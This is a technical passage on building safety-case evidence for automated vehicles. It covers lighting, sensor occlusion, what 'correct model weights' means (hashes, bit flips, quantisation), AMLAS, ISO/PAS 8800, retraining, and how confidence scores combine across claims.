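Raising the light from 0 to 10 lux made almost no difference for a pedestrian in black, but raising it from 10 to 20 lux made a large one. Street lighting didn't help at any tested level when the pedestrian wore reflective strips. The Honda didn't brake for the strips or the jacket at any light level. Each combination had at most three trials on each side of the road, so the exact percentages could easily change, but a car that never brakes for reflective strips probably has a real problem with them. An entry for the Mazda that assumed "at least 20 lux" would therefore need a second entry about clothing.

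Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars may have interpreted the strips as separate pieces instead of one person. They wonder whether proper safety clothing, with strips on a fluorescent background, would avoid this. The American motoring association AAA partly answered this question in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It tested four 2024 and 2025 cars at 40 km/h with a dummy in ordinary clothes and in a fluorescent outfit of the type road workers wear. The outfit did no harm by day, but at night its effect ranged from fewer collisions to a complete failure to detect the dummy, depending on the car.

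In the same tests, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night runs, compared with none when AAA tested earlier versions in 2019. An entry based on a 2019 car would be too pessimistic for a new one, and neither result transfers to an ADS with different sensors. LIDAR, for example, supplies its own light and may hardly depend on street lamps. The range in an entry therefore has to come from tests of the car in question.

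### Flashing lights

Flashing lights can impair detection even when the average light level is adequate. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car with red and blue emergency lights, then ran several open-source detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence in the parked car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated and sometimes fell below 0.4. A system with a confidence threshold like SMIRK's 0.448 would miss the car during those dips.

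In a separate recording with blue lights, the detectors' confidence varied about 1.3 times a second, the same rate as the flashing. A vehicle at 40 km/h travels 8.5 metres in one cycle. The misses are therefore not independent of each other, although the crash-risk calculation by Salay and colleagues assumes they are. In tests of three trackers, tracking software did not fill the gaps. Blue lights had little effect on one detector, but with red and blue lights its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20% of images. Feldman and colleagues didn't have access to Tesla's detector, and they measured whether the detectors found the car, not a pedestrian beside it.

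They also recorded a car as daylight faded and found that flashing did more harm in the dark. One detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 at 0 lux. But they give the brightest level as 160,000 lux, which is more than direct midday sun normally provides and very unlikely to be right for the last few hours before nightfall. The comparison between light and dark is still useful, but the 160,000 lux figure shouldn't go into a range without a new measurement.

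A car could use a trained detector to check for flashing lights. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) reports detection rates above 91% by day and 99% by night, but the system lost a small emergency light beyond 60 metres. That range is more than enough for a car to stop at 40 km/h. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after half a second needs 69 metres, so it would detect a small light too late to stop before reaching it.

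### Three meanings of "occluded"

Engineers use "occlusion" for at least three situations, and a remedy for one may be useless for another. Mud can cover the camera, a parked van can hide a pedestrian completely, or a parked car can hide part of a pedestrian, such as their legs. Washing the lens helps only with mud. A better detector may help with the partly hidden pedestrian, but no detector can find a pedestrian if no light from them reaches the camera.

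| Situation | Useful quantity | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Covered sensor | Size, position and duration of the blocked patch | Cleaning, or a second sensor |
| Fully hidden object | Distance to the nearest place where someone could step out | Lower speed |
| Partly visible object | Share of the object in view | Training and testing the detector on such objects |

### Dirt on the sensor

The share of the lens covered by dirt is a poor measure of safety, because even a small patch can hide a pedestrian. At 15 metres, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide fills an angle of about 6.5° by 1.9°. If the camera's view is 60° by 40°, the pedestrian takes up roughly 0.5% of it. A limit of "at most 5% blocked" would allow a patch about ten times that size.

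Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, tested how much the position of dirt matters. They took 691 recorded street scenes with a road user in the car's path and added artificial dirt or glare, either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the image. They then gave the images to driving models of the same general type as SimLingo, which turn images into a planned path. The dirt changed the plan only when it covered the road user. In one scene with a pedestrian 11.6 metres ahead, the planned path accelerated and reached the pedestrian.

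Two of the three models kept or increased their speed when the dirt hid the road user, and one of these had more collisions as a result. The third slowed down, which is safer, but had more collisions in fog. A developer who had tested it only with dirt might have concluded that it handles poor visibility well. All of these collisions are calculated overlaps between a planned path and recorded traffic, so the models could not correct a plan a moment later.

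The effect of dirt also depended on how long it lasted. If only the latest image was dirty, the dirt had little effect. Guo and Song used this to design a repair that fills the dirty area from the last clean image, or replaces the whole image if more than a quarter of it is lost. The repair reduced collisions without retraining. But when the dirt persisted, the clean image was two seconds old. A car at 40 km/h travels 22 metres in that time, and a pedestrian who stepped out after the dirt landed would not appear in the old image. The repair can therefore cover only a short gap while the car cleans its camera or slows down.

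Cleaning has limits as well. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, built a device for under €100 that blows air across a camera lens to keep rain off. They filmed a pedestrian for 100 seconds in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Images in which the detector found the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Dry | 100% |
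| Rain, no air jet | 8.3% |
| Rain, with air jet | 41.6% |

With the air jet on, the detector found the pedestrian five times as often but still missed the pedestrian in most images. The test used one camera in one rainy December setting, so these detection rates may not apply elsewhere. The table should therefore state the assumption that the camera's view is clear enough with the jet on, not just that the jet is on.

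The car also has to detect when its camera is dirty. The braking standard in the eCFR requires cars to detect continuously when an obstruction reduces their performance, and to warn the driver with a light. An ADS has no driver to warn, so it has to slow down, pull over or rely on another sensor.

A blockage detector needs its own claim and test, like any other component. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found imprecise labels and data leakage in WoodScape, a dataset for training and testing such detectors. Data leakage here means that information from the test images had got into the training images. Because of these two problems, a good score on WoodScape is weak evidence that a detector works.

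*Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) provides adjustable faults for testing the whole car's perception: dirt and water with an opacity of 0.1 to 0.3, LIDAR blind spots of 30°, 60° or 90°, and the loss of 0% to 99% of LIDAR points. A developer can copy these values into an entry. The ranges also show what the test didn't cover, such as dirt with an opacity of 0.6.

### Hidden and half-hidden pedestrians

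A car's sensors can't detect whether a pedestrian is hidden behind a van. In the comparison by Hawkins and colleagues, the system's belief about an object has only two values, present or absent. A third value, "unknown", would be more accurate for the space behind the van, and the car should drive at a speed that is safe whether or not someone is there.

That speed follows from the stopping distance. Suppose a pedestrian could step out 8 metres ahead. With the delay and braking from the 40 km/h example, a car at 27 km/h stops in 7.8 metres. The entry should therefore require the software that sets the speed to ensure that the car can always stop before the nearest place from which someone could emerge. Nobody could guarantee an assumption such as "no pedestrians behind parked vans". The requirement still assumes that the software correctly identifies those places and that the pedestrian doesn't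 run out even closer to the car.

The developer can test how detection of pedestrians falls as less of the body is visible. SMIRK's "occluded" images, which show people at the edge of the picture, can't replace this test. If tests show reliable detection when at least half of the body is visible, the claim can cover those pedestrians, and the speed rule can treat everyone else as hidden.

### A sensor that needs something in its way

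DeepNNCar's wheel sensor "can be occluded by plastic piece on wheel", and it probably needs this occlusion to work. The sensor is an infrared opto-coupler, which typically has a small lamp facing a light detector. The plastic piece probably passes between them each time the wheel turns and interrupts the beam, and the software counts the interruptions. If a reviewer mistook the occlusion for a hazard and removed the plastic, the car could not measure its speed.

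The entry should therefore require the plastic to block the beam once per turn and leave it clear for the rest of the turn. If the plastic falls off, or if dirt blocks the beam permanently, the count stops and the software may treat the car as stationary. The follower might then not brake.

The published ranges help in designing a check. The sensor's row covers 16 to 160 revolutions per minute, and the speed row goes up to 1 metre per second. The upper limits match if the wheel is about 12 centimetres across, which is plausible for such a car. With one interruption per turn, signals are 0.375 seconds apart at top speed and 3.75 seconds apart at the lowest speed. A check that waits one second for a signal would work at half a metre per second but give constant false alarms at the lowest speed. Adding more plastic pieces would shorten the time between signals.

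### When an assumption should become something else

An entry can stay an assumption if someone outside the project guarantees the condition and the developer can check it, as with the lighting of DeepNNCar's track. Otherwise, the developer has three alternatives.

A condition can become an ODD limit if the car can recognise it early enough and the operator can accept not driving in it. A car can easily predict low sun from the time and its location. But the sun takes at least an hour to sink the last 15°, so the fleet would have to avoid streets that lead towards the sunset for that long on every clear evening. A city robotaxi service might accept a ban on driving in thick fog, but probably not this one. The car can't recognise flashing lights early enough to make them a limit, because an ambulance can arrive while the car is already driving.

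If another part of the car can create an assumed condition, the assumption should become a requirement on that part. *ICanC* (2025) describes a system that turns on an extra lamp to help the camera when it judges that an object is dangerous. This makes street lighting less important, but the pedestrian's safety then depends on the system that controls the lamp. That system recognised 72.7% of dangerous situations, which *ICanC* calls acceptable. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 35 scenarios, of which 11 were dangerous and the system missed 3. With only 11 dangerous scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 56%. Leaving the lamp on all night would use more energy, but the light would no longer depend on the system recognising danger.

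The remaining conditions should become claims, because nobody can guarantee them and the car can't avoid them. If pedestrians may wear reflective strips, the developer has to show that the car detects pedestrians wearing them.

The entries for the road car and the wheel sensor are below. The 20 lux, the sun angles and the wheel sensor's plastic piece come from the sources, and the other limits are illustrative. At 40 km/h, the car travels 5.6 metres during the half second that a dirty lens leaves it without a view, so the claimed detection distance has to rise from 15 metres to 20.

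| Condition | Range | Who guarantees it | Check | Response if it fails | Treat as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street lighting at crossings, 1.5 m above the road | At least 20 lux | City lighting department | Yearly survey; camera exposure on every trip | High beams; slow to 27 km/h | Assumption |
| Thick fog | Visibility of at least 100 m | Nobody | LIDAR and camera range, every second | Leave the road at the next safe place | ODD limit |
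| Blocked patch on the camera window | At most 1° wide, or gone within 0.5 s | Washer system | Blockage detector, ten times a second | Slow down and wash; pull over if the patch remains | Requirement on the washer; separate claim for the blockage detector |
| Distance to a place where a hidden pedestrian could emerge | At least the stopping distance | Speed-control software | Map of hidden areas, ten times a second | Slow down, to 27 km/h at 8 m | Requirement on speed control |
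| Visible share of a pedestrian | At least 50% | Nobody | Tests with partly covered dummies | Treat the area as hidden | Claim |
| Sun ahead, less than 15° high and within 25° of the car's heading | All such angles | Nobody | Track tests at sunrise and sunset | Rely on radar and LIDAR; slow down | Claim |
| Flashing emergency lights nearby | All common colours and patterns | Nobody | Night tests with a pedestrian beside the lights | Slow down and keep away | Claim |
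| Plastic piece in DeepNNCar's wheel sensor | Blocks the beam once per turn, clear otherwise | Person who maintains the car | Spin the wheel by hand; compare the count with the motor signal | Stop the car | Assumption |

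## Saying what "correct model weights" means

Two rows in DeepNNCar's table depend on a neural network, and both list the assumption that its weights "are correct". The obstacle-detection row (G5) uses MobileNet V2, a small network for analysing images. The other row (G10) covers one of the car's two alternative steering programs, in which a network turns camera images into steering angles. Ramakrishna and colleagues don't define "correct", and the word could mean any of three things:

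| Meaning | Example of a failure | How to check it | Place in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is uncorrupted | A download stops halfway | Compare codes computed from the file | Assumption |
| The car has the file that the testers used | A technician installs last month's model | Compare the same codes with the test report | Assumption |
| The network has learned the right behaviour | It misses black cars | Test it on images and on the track | Claim |

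A computer can check the first two in seconds without driving the car. A perfect copy of a bad model would pass both checks, so they don't show whether the network is good.

The steering row also assumes that the network was trained on the track being driven. This is easier to check, because the training records should show which tracks were used. It also limits the claim, since good laps on a familiar track are weak evidence about an unfamiliar one. The row needs to specify the direction of travel as well, because if every training lap ran clockwise, the training data won't include the views from an anticlockwise lap.

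### Assuming what the test should show

Under the third meaning, the obstacle-detection row becomes "the network detects cars, assuming that the network detects cars". That is true of any network, including one with random weights. In the formula for assumptions that occasionally fail, P(failure | A) would be zero by definition, so all the risk would be in the second half of the formula, which nobody has measured.

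This mistake is easy to make, because "weights are correct" looks like a routine check of a file.

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, write the claim about a network as a contract, which makes the mistake easier to spot:

for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

M(i) is the network's output for input i. A stands for the assumptions, such as "at most half of the pedestrian is hidden", and G for the guarantee, such as "the network finds the pedestrian". A depends only on the input, so it cannot include a statement about whether M(i) is right. An evidence table can use a slightly wider rule, in which an assumption in a network's own row can describe its input, its file or the computer that runs it, but not the quality of its output. Other rows may rely on that quality. For example, the braking claim can assume that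 the detector works if the detector's row supports this with tests.

### Hashes, signatures and start-up checks

SHA-256, a common way to compute a cryptographic hash, produces a 64-character code from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the code completely, and two different files practically never produce the same code by accident.

If the testers put the hash of the weights file in their report, the car can compare it with the hash of its own copy. A match confirms that the weights are correct in the first two senses. A mismatch could mean that the file is damaged or that it is a different version, and the car shouldn't drive in either case. A tool like the one Sorokin and colleagues used could also link each row to the exact file tested.

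The car also needs a reliable copy of the expected hash. In a signed release, the developer lists every file with its hash and adds a digital signature, a code that takes a secret key to produce but that any car can check with a public key. Signatures also make deliberate tampering harder, as long as the secret key stays secret. Older releases have valid signatures too, so the car must also check the version.

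At start-up, the car's computer verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and keeps the car from driving if anything differs. The car is stationary at that point, so this is one of the few assumptions in the table that can fail without putting anyone at risk. The check covers only the file in storage, and the weights can still change after the computer copies them into working memory.

### Flipped bits in memory

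Cosmic radiation or a very low operating voltage can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. The effect depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its least significant bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes faults in the weights from faults in the temporary values that a network computes for each image. Programs typically load the weights only once, so a damaged weight affects every image until the computer reloads it. At ten images a second, it affects 36,000 images an hour, and the errors on those images are not independent.

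Researchers study this by flipping bits on purpose. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) reports that a fault had a 0.4% to 4.2% chance of causing a safety-related error in an object detector, depending on the set-up. The experiments start with a fault already present, so a developer also needs to know how often bits flip in the car's memory.

The damage didn't always appear in average scores. Flipping bits in one detector's temporary values changed its average precision by less than 0.1%, yet 0.7% of images lost more than 30% of their correct detections. Permanent faults could be far worse, producing false objects that covered up to about 83% of the image. A car would probably brake for an object that size.

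Random fault-injection experiments can also understate the danger. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) points out that most randomly timed faults never coincide with a critical moment, such as a pedestrian stepping out. It therefore proposes choosing which bit to flip and when to flip it.

Error-correcting memory offers some protection by storing extra bits with the data. The common type that *Global Clipper* (2024) describes can correct one flipped bit but only detect two, and three or more may go undetected. The table entry therefore needs a response for errors that the memory detects but can't correct, such as stopping the car and reloading the weights. The car's computer can also recompute the hash of the weights in memory during the drive. Doing this once a minute would limit how long a damaged weight stays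 in use, but it would be too slow to prevent a crash, since a car at 40 km/h covers about 670 metres in that time.

### What a matching hash misses

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers, but a car's computer often runs it with 8-bit integers (INT8), which take a quarter of the memory. This conversion, called quantisation, rounds each number to one of 256 values on a chosen scale. If the conversion happens after the hash check, the hash matches but the car computes with different numbers from those in the checked file.

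Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, measured the effect of conversion on detectors trained with 70,000 driving images. The large detector was better than the small one before conversion but worse afterwards. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) reports on a detector that finds people from a drone. The detector's score barely fell when its developers chose the scale well, but the software library's default method halved the score with identical weights.

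Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, found an even larger drop. A Qualcomm chip ignored the scales in the model file and ran without reporting an error, while its accuracy fell almost to zero. The scores below measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Network | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large road-user detector (Karjol and Hanna) | 32-bit to 8-bit | 0.595 | 0.456 |
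| Small road-user detector (Karjol and Hanna) | 32-bit to 8-bit | 0.533 | 0.502 |
| Drone's person detector (*Moving Like a Human*) | Well-chosen scale to default scale, both 8-bit | 0.694 | 0.361 |
| Image classifier (Shin) | Chip ignored the file's scales | 0.75 | 0.005 |

After the conversion, the share of objects found by the small road-user detector fell from 48% to 42%. For a claim about missed pedestrians, that drop matters more than the detector's score, which fell by only 6%. Karjol and Hanna ran these tests on a desktop graphics card, so the figures for a car's own computer could differ again.

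The same 8-bit model file can give different results on different processors. When Shin ran one image classifier on several processors using 32-bit numbers, every pair compared gave the same answer for all 1,000 images. With 8-bit integers, two processors that used the same arithmetic routine still agreed on all 1,000, but pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. Overall accuracy stayed the same because the gains and losses cancelled out, so an ordinary test report would not show the difference. If a car compares the outputs of two different computers as a safeguard, they could disagree on about 4% of images even when neither is faulty. The 8-bit version also ran about twice as fast on some processors and up to 1.8 times slower on others, which could undermine a claim about braking delay.

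Results for bad weather may not apply to a lower-precision version of the model either. *CrowdCC* (2026) measured how much accuracy crowd-counting networks lose on degraded images, and how much that loss changes at lower precision. The median change was 0.04 percentage points with 16-bit numbers and 1.91 with 8-bit integers. With 8-bit integers, the loss shrank in 60 of the 104 comparisons and grew in 44. A developer therefore can't just add a safety margin on the assumption that the 8-bit version is always a little worse.

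A hash of the weights also misses changes elsewhere in the car:

| What changed | Possible result | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Image preprocessing | New software swaps red and blue | Run stored images through the whole program and compare the outputs |
| Camera calibration | A camera mounted 1° off places a pedestrian 50 m away about 87 cm to the side | Measure a target at a known position |
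| Map | The car expects a crossing at its old location | Hash and date of the map |
| Settings | A higher confidence threshold hides pedestrians | Hash of the settings file |
| Processor | Different rounding or speed | Processor model; timed run on stored images |

The simplest remedy is to sign and hash the whole release, including the converted model, code, settings and map, and to list the processor in the row. Stored test images can reveal many of the remaining problems. Shin's results suggest that two cars with the same processor and software should produce identical outputs, so even one difference is worth investigating. Stored images bypass the camera, so they can't reveal a bent bracket or a scratched lens.

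### Showing that the network has learned the right behaviour

Showing that weights are correct in the third sense requires tests and an argument that the tests are good enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the York method that Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK. The method has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

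AMLAS requires three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. Once they consider a model ready for release, it is tested on verification data they have never seen. Developers can always find a model that handles a particular image, so if they knew the verification images, they might correct the model's errors on those images without fixing the general weakness.

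The people who collect verification data also have a different aim, which is to break the model in realistic ways. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car with its high beams on in fog, on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Ordinary driving data is unlikely to include this combination. For DeepNNCar's steering network, the test laps must at least differ from the training laps, even though both are on the same track.

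All three sets have to meet requirements of four kinds:

| Property | Example from AMLAS |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Images come from a camera position like the one on the car |
| Completeness | Images cover sunlight, cloud, headlamps on rural roads and lit streets |
| Accuracy | Labels mark the edge of the pedestrian nearest the road |
| Balance | A model for detecting kidney failure learned from data that was 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for women too |

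Completeness soon requires a lot of data. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. One image of each would show that no combination is missing, but not how well the system handles any of them. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate of at most 1% takes about 300 images with no failures, or about 5 million across all combinations. In practice, a developer has to decide which combinations are dangerous enough to test separately and explain why gaps elsewhere are acceptable.

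AMLAS provides places for such explanations. Its GSN diagrams mark certain links with a black square, called an assurance claim point, where a separate argument has to show why the data or the training process deserves confidence. For test results, Burton and colleagues list four claims that this argument should support:

- The test images can reveal the faults that matter.
- They represent what the car will encounter.
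- A good score corresponds to good performance on the road.
- The result extends to situations that nobody anticipated.

They also examined the first claim in an experiment with a small pedestrian-recognition network. They looked for parts of the network that respond to the lower half of the body, then masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian. Ten of these parts responded in 80% to 85% of cases without the mask, but in only 5% to 25% with it. The network therefore relied partly on people's legs, which a parked car would hide. The experiment measured activity inside the network rather than missed pedestrians, so it doesn't show that the network fails. But it does show which images the testers should add, and a count of missed pedestrians would not have explained why they were missed.

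Hawkins and colleagues also require evidence that the computer used for testing adequately represents the one in the car. AMLAS doesn't develop that part of the argument, and Shin's results suggest that it needs as much care as the data. AMLAS also takes the acceptable level of risk as an input rather than determining it.

### What the car industry expects

The industry's own guidance for AI is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a Publicly Available Specification, a step short of a full international standard. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to cover AI in safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds.

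The specification addresses three sources of risk in AI: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. These roughly match the three meanings of "correct weights" in reverse order. A network that has learned to ignore black cars has an output insufficiency, installing the wrong file during release is a systematic error, and a flipped bit is a random hardware error. A developer who writes only "weights are correct" combines three risks that need different evidence.

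ISO expects developers to build an assurance argument for each project, and gives guidance on data, verification, safety analysis and operation. A draft from August 2024 also includes sections on demonstrating safety in the target execution environment and on analysing differences, where a conversion to 8-bit integers would belong. But ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because the uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly, so developers still have to justify their own thresholds.

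*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) recommends first deciding which parts of a system ISO 26262 still covers. The program that compares hashes is ordinary software, so ISO 26262 is probably enough for it, but the detector also needs ISO/PAS 8800.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more serious criticism. It argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that this hasn't been done for Level 3 systems. Salay and colleagues tried to do it with their crash-risk calculation, and even for a single hazard they needed many assumptions about the rest of the car.

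### Retraining the obstacle detector

ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate part on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying a model. For example, suppose DeepNNCar's developers want the car to brake in dimmer light. They add dim images to the training data and retrain the obstacle detector, without changing the network's size or structure.

| Row | Existing evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection (G5) | Lost | The testers used different weights |
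| Camera (G1) | Kept for the old light range only | The camera is the same, but nobody has tested it in dimmer light |
| LIDAR, wheel sensor, speed, obstacle distance, wheel slip (G2, G3, G6, G8, G9) | Kept | None of them uses the detector or needs light from the lamps |
| Lane detection, position, steering programs (G4, G7, G10, G11) | Kept for the old light range only | They depend on camera images but not on the detector |
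| Braking manager (G12) | Kept for tests with prepared inputs | Joint tests with the old detector no longer count |
| Driving manager, signal applicator (G13, G14) | Kept if timing is unchanged | All the programs share one Raspberry Pi |
| Top claim about braking | Lost until new tests pass | It depends on G5 |

Retraining also invalidates the obstacle-detection row's evidence for bright light, even though the developers wanted to change only the behaviour in dim light. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that an edit affects only one function. Retraining can change every weight, so nobody can identify the part of the network that handles bright images and show that it is unchanged. The developers can reuse the labelled images, test procedure and threshold, so repeating the test takes much less work than running it the first time.

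Sorokin and colleagues consider a similar case, in which developers may retrain the detector in a self-parking car with data from the road. Their tool saves work when the first re-run results are unchanged. A retrained detector will almost always give slightly different results, so the tool would have to re-run everything up to the braking claim.

The update itself also needs evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the argument about a change into three claims: that the change is adequate, that the developer implements and deploys it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. A new hash helps show that the update was deployed correctly, but not that the change is adequate. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage of AMLAS for every update, including tests of the complete system.

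### The limits of regression testing

A regression test reruns old tests on a new version to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The old test images for the retrained detector all show bright scenes, so passing these tests provides no evidence about how it performs in dim light.

The new model can also fail on new images without changing the total score. If the old and new models each miss 20 of 1,000 images, the two sets of misses might not overlap at all. Shin's processors disagreed in this way on about 4% of images without any change in accuracy. Testers therefore have to compare the models image by image and look closely at every new miss, especially if the new misses show the same kind of object.

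Small test suites can easily miss rare faults. If retraining introduces a fault that affects 1 encounter in 1,000, a suite of 500 independent encounters has about a 61% chance of missing it. Repeating the same suite after each release doesn't improve those odds. Once developers have retrained the model to pass the suite, they need new verification data.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest shadow deployment as one way to find situations that no existing test includes. The new model runs in the real environment while a stable system stays in control. Every disagreement between the old detector and the new one is a candidate for a new test. But the developers can't observe how the car would have moved with the new detector in control. On DeepNNCar, one Raspberry Pi would also have to run both detectors, and the extra load could delay the brakes.

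## Combining the rows into one argument

If a developer uses a row's claim to support a larger one, the larger claim needs the row's assumptions too. With → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and":

if A₁ → C₁, A₂ → C₂ and (C₁ ∧ C₂) → P, then (A₁ ∧ A₂) → P

P is the parent claim, C₁ and C₂ are its children, and A₁ and A₂ are the children's assumptions. Ramakrishna and colleagues apply this rule to DeepNNCar, so a parent's assumptions include all those of its children. The emergency-braking claim depends on eight rows with 16 assumptions when the leader is stationary. If the leader is moving, the claim also depends on lane detection and position, which add four more assumptions.

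The parent claim can omit an assumption if another claim in the argument establishes it. For example, the wheel-slip row (G9) assumes that the wheel sensor works, which the sensor's row (G3) supports with a test. But the claim has to match the assumption exactly. The obstacle-detection row (G5) assumes that the software receives a frame from the camera, while the claim in the camera row (G1) is only that the camera captures an image. If a cable comes loose, the camera could capture an image that never reaches the software.

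### Comparing the ranges

A developer can find many problems by sorting the inherited assumptions and claims by physical quantity. Since all the rows have to hold at once, the parent claim covers only the range they have in common:

| Quantity | Ranges in the rows | Range left for the braking claim |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the leader | 0.1–1 m (G1, G5); 0–12 m (G2, G8) | 0.1–1 m |
| Direction of the obstacle | 0–359° (G2); 150–180° (G8) | 150–180° |
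| Follower's speed | 0–1 m/s (G6); 16–160 wheel turns per minute (G3) | About 0.1–1 m/s |

The claim in the current-speed row covers all speeds from zero, but the evidence for its sensor starts at 16 turns per minute, which is about 0.1 metres per second if the wheel is 12 centimetres across. The software might therefore treat a follower moving at 0.05 metres per second as stationary, and the safety case doesn't cover stationary followers.

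The rows conflict when their ranges don't overlap. Suppose any lamp bright enough for the camera also reflected off the shiny floor and broke lane detection. Both rows could be correct, but no lighting would satisfy both. The combined argument would still be valid, since a conditional claim can't be refuted if its conditions are never met, but it would not apply to any actual drive.

Ramakrishna and colleagues were working on a related check called evidence coverage. Evidence passes if it needs no assumptions beyond those the claim already makes, and they would score it higher the fewer it needs. A camera test at 800 to 1,000 lumens would fail this check if the claim covers any light above 100 lumens. The score is less informative than whether the evidence passes, because a single assumption that the network's weights are correct may be riskier than three about the power supply.

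### One dark corridor, five rows

Only the camera row sets a minimum light level, but lane detection (G4), obstacle detection (G5) and both steering programs (G10 and G11) use the camera's images, so a dark corridor undermines all five rows. When both cars are moving, darkness also affects the car's position (G7), which depends on lane detection, and the braking manager (G12), which depends on position.

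This is easy to miss when reading one row at a time. The four rows that use the images assume that a frame arrives from the camera, and in a dark corridor it does, but the frame is almost black. Someone who checked only the obstacle-detection row could find all of its assumptions true.

To find shared dependencies, a developer can copy each assumption into every row that uses the component's output, directly or through other components, and then look for repeats:

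| Condition | Rows that state it | Other rows that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough light for the camera | G1 | G4, G5, G10, G11; G7 and G12 when both cars move |
| LIDAR's scan motor works | G2 | G8, G12 |
| Wheel sensor is mounted on the chassis | G3 | G6, G9, G12 |

Shared dependencies also show which components can back each other up. DeepNNCar has two steering programs, but neither can replace the other in the dark. The LIDAR would still measure distances in the dark, but that isn't enough to support the braking claim, which requires the car to detect the leader with its camera as well as measure the distance. A car that braked on either signal would cope better with darkness, but it might also brake for walls.

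In a safety case with thousands of claims, tracing the effects of a change by hand is impractical. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) recommends recording links between claims and the files behind them, so that a tool can find every affected part of the argument. The tool can only follow dependencies that someone has recorded, such as the steering programs' need for light.

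### Turning an expert's ratings into a score

Ramakrishna and colleagues also give the top claim a confidence score. An expert first divides the evidence for each component into attributes and rates them from 0 to 1. The ratings for the LIDAR include:

| Attribute | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Precision by distance | 0.8 at 0–3 m; 0.6 at 3–6 m; 0.5 at 6–12 m |
| Precision by scan rate | 0.4 at two scans a second; 0.6 at four |
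| Programming language | 0.5 for Python; 0.8 for C++ |
| Developer's software knowledge | 0.4 for programming; 0.7 for communication protocols |

These are judgements informed by tests. A rating of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the LIDAR's readings are accurate.

The expert then chooses weights by intuition and combines the ratings with a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory. This theory allows some belief to remain undecided, whereas ordinary probability divides it all between "true" and "false". Suppose the rating of 0.8 for short distances supports the claim that the LIDAR is reliable and leaves 0.2 undecided, while the rating of 0.6 for scan rate leaves 0.4 undecided. If the two sources are independent, only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 remains undecided, and belief in the claim rises to 0.92. The weighted method that Ramakrishna and colleagues adopt gives 0.77 if both attributes have equal weight,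 which is 0.15 lower for the same ratings.

At 6 to 12 metres, the same weighted calculation gives 0.63, but the LIDAR has a single row whose claim covers 0 to 12 metres. A score of 0.77 would be too high for the far end of that range, and 0.63 would be too low for emergency braking, which happens within a metre of the leader. Splitting the row at 3 and 6 metres would solve this.

Weighting can also hide a serious fault. Suppose the expert rated the LIDAR's precision at only 0.05 but gave its software 0.8 because it was written in C++. With equal weights and the rest of each rating left undecided, the combined score would be 0.55. The software rating would raise the score of a sensor that can hardly measure distance above the 0.5 given for precision at 6 to 12 metres.

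### Three claims at 0.9

Once every tested claim has a score, Ramakrishna and colleagues pass the scores up the tree. A parent claim gets the lowest of its children's scores if it needs all of them (AND), or the highest if any one is enough (OR).

The published argument for braking rests on three tested claims, about the camera, the LIDAR and the wheel sensor. Suppose that each has a score of 0.9, and treat this as the probability that the claim is true. The probability that all three are true depends on how their failures overlap:

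| How the claims fail | Probability that all three are true |
|---|---|
| Always together | 0.9 |
| Independently | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
| Never together | 1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.7 |

The combined probability is at least 0.7 however the claims depend on each other, and the minimum rule always gives the most favourable possible value. That rule would be right if the same dark corridor disabled all three sensors, but the LIDAR and the wheel sensor don't need the corridor's lamps. The difference between the methods grows with the number of claims. For ten claims at 0.9, the minimum rule still gives 0.9, while assuming independence gives 0.35 and the guaranteed lower limit is zero.

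With a moving leader, each of the three sensors appears at the end of two branches. Multiplying up the tree would therefore count every sensor twice and give 0.53 instead of the correct 0.729.

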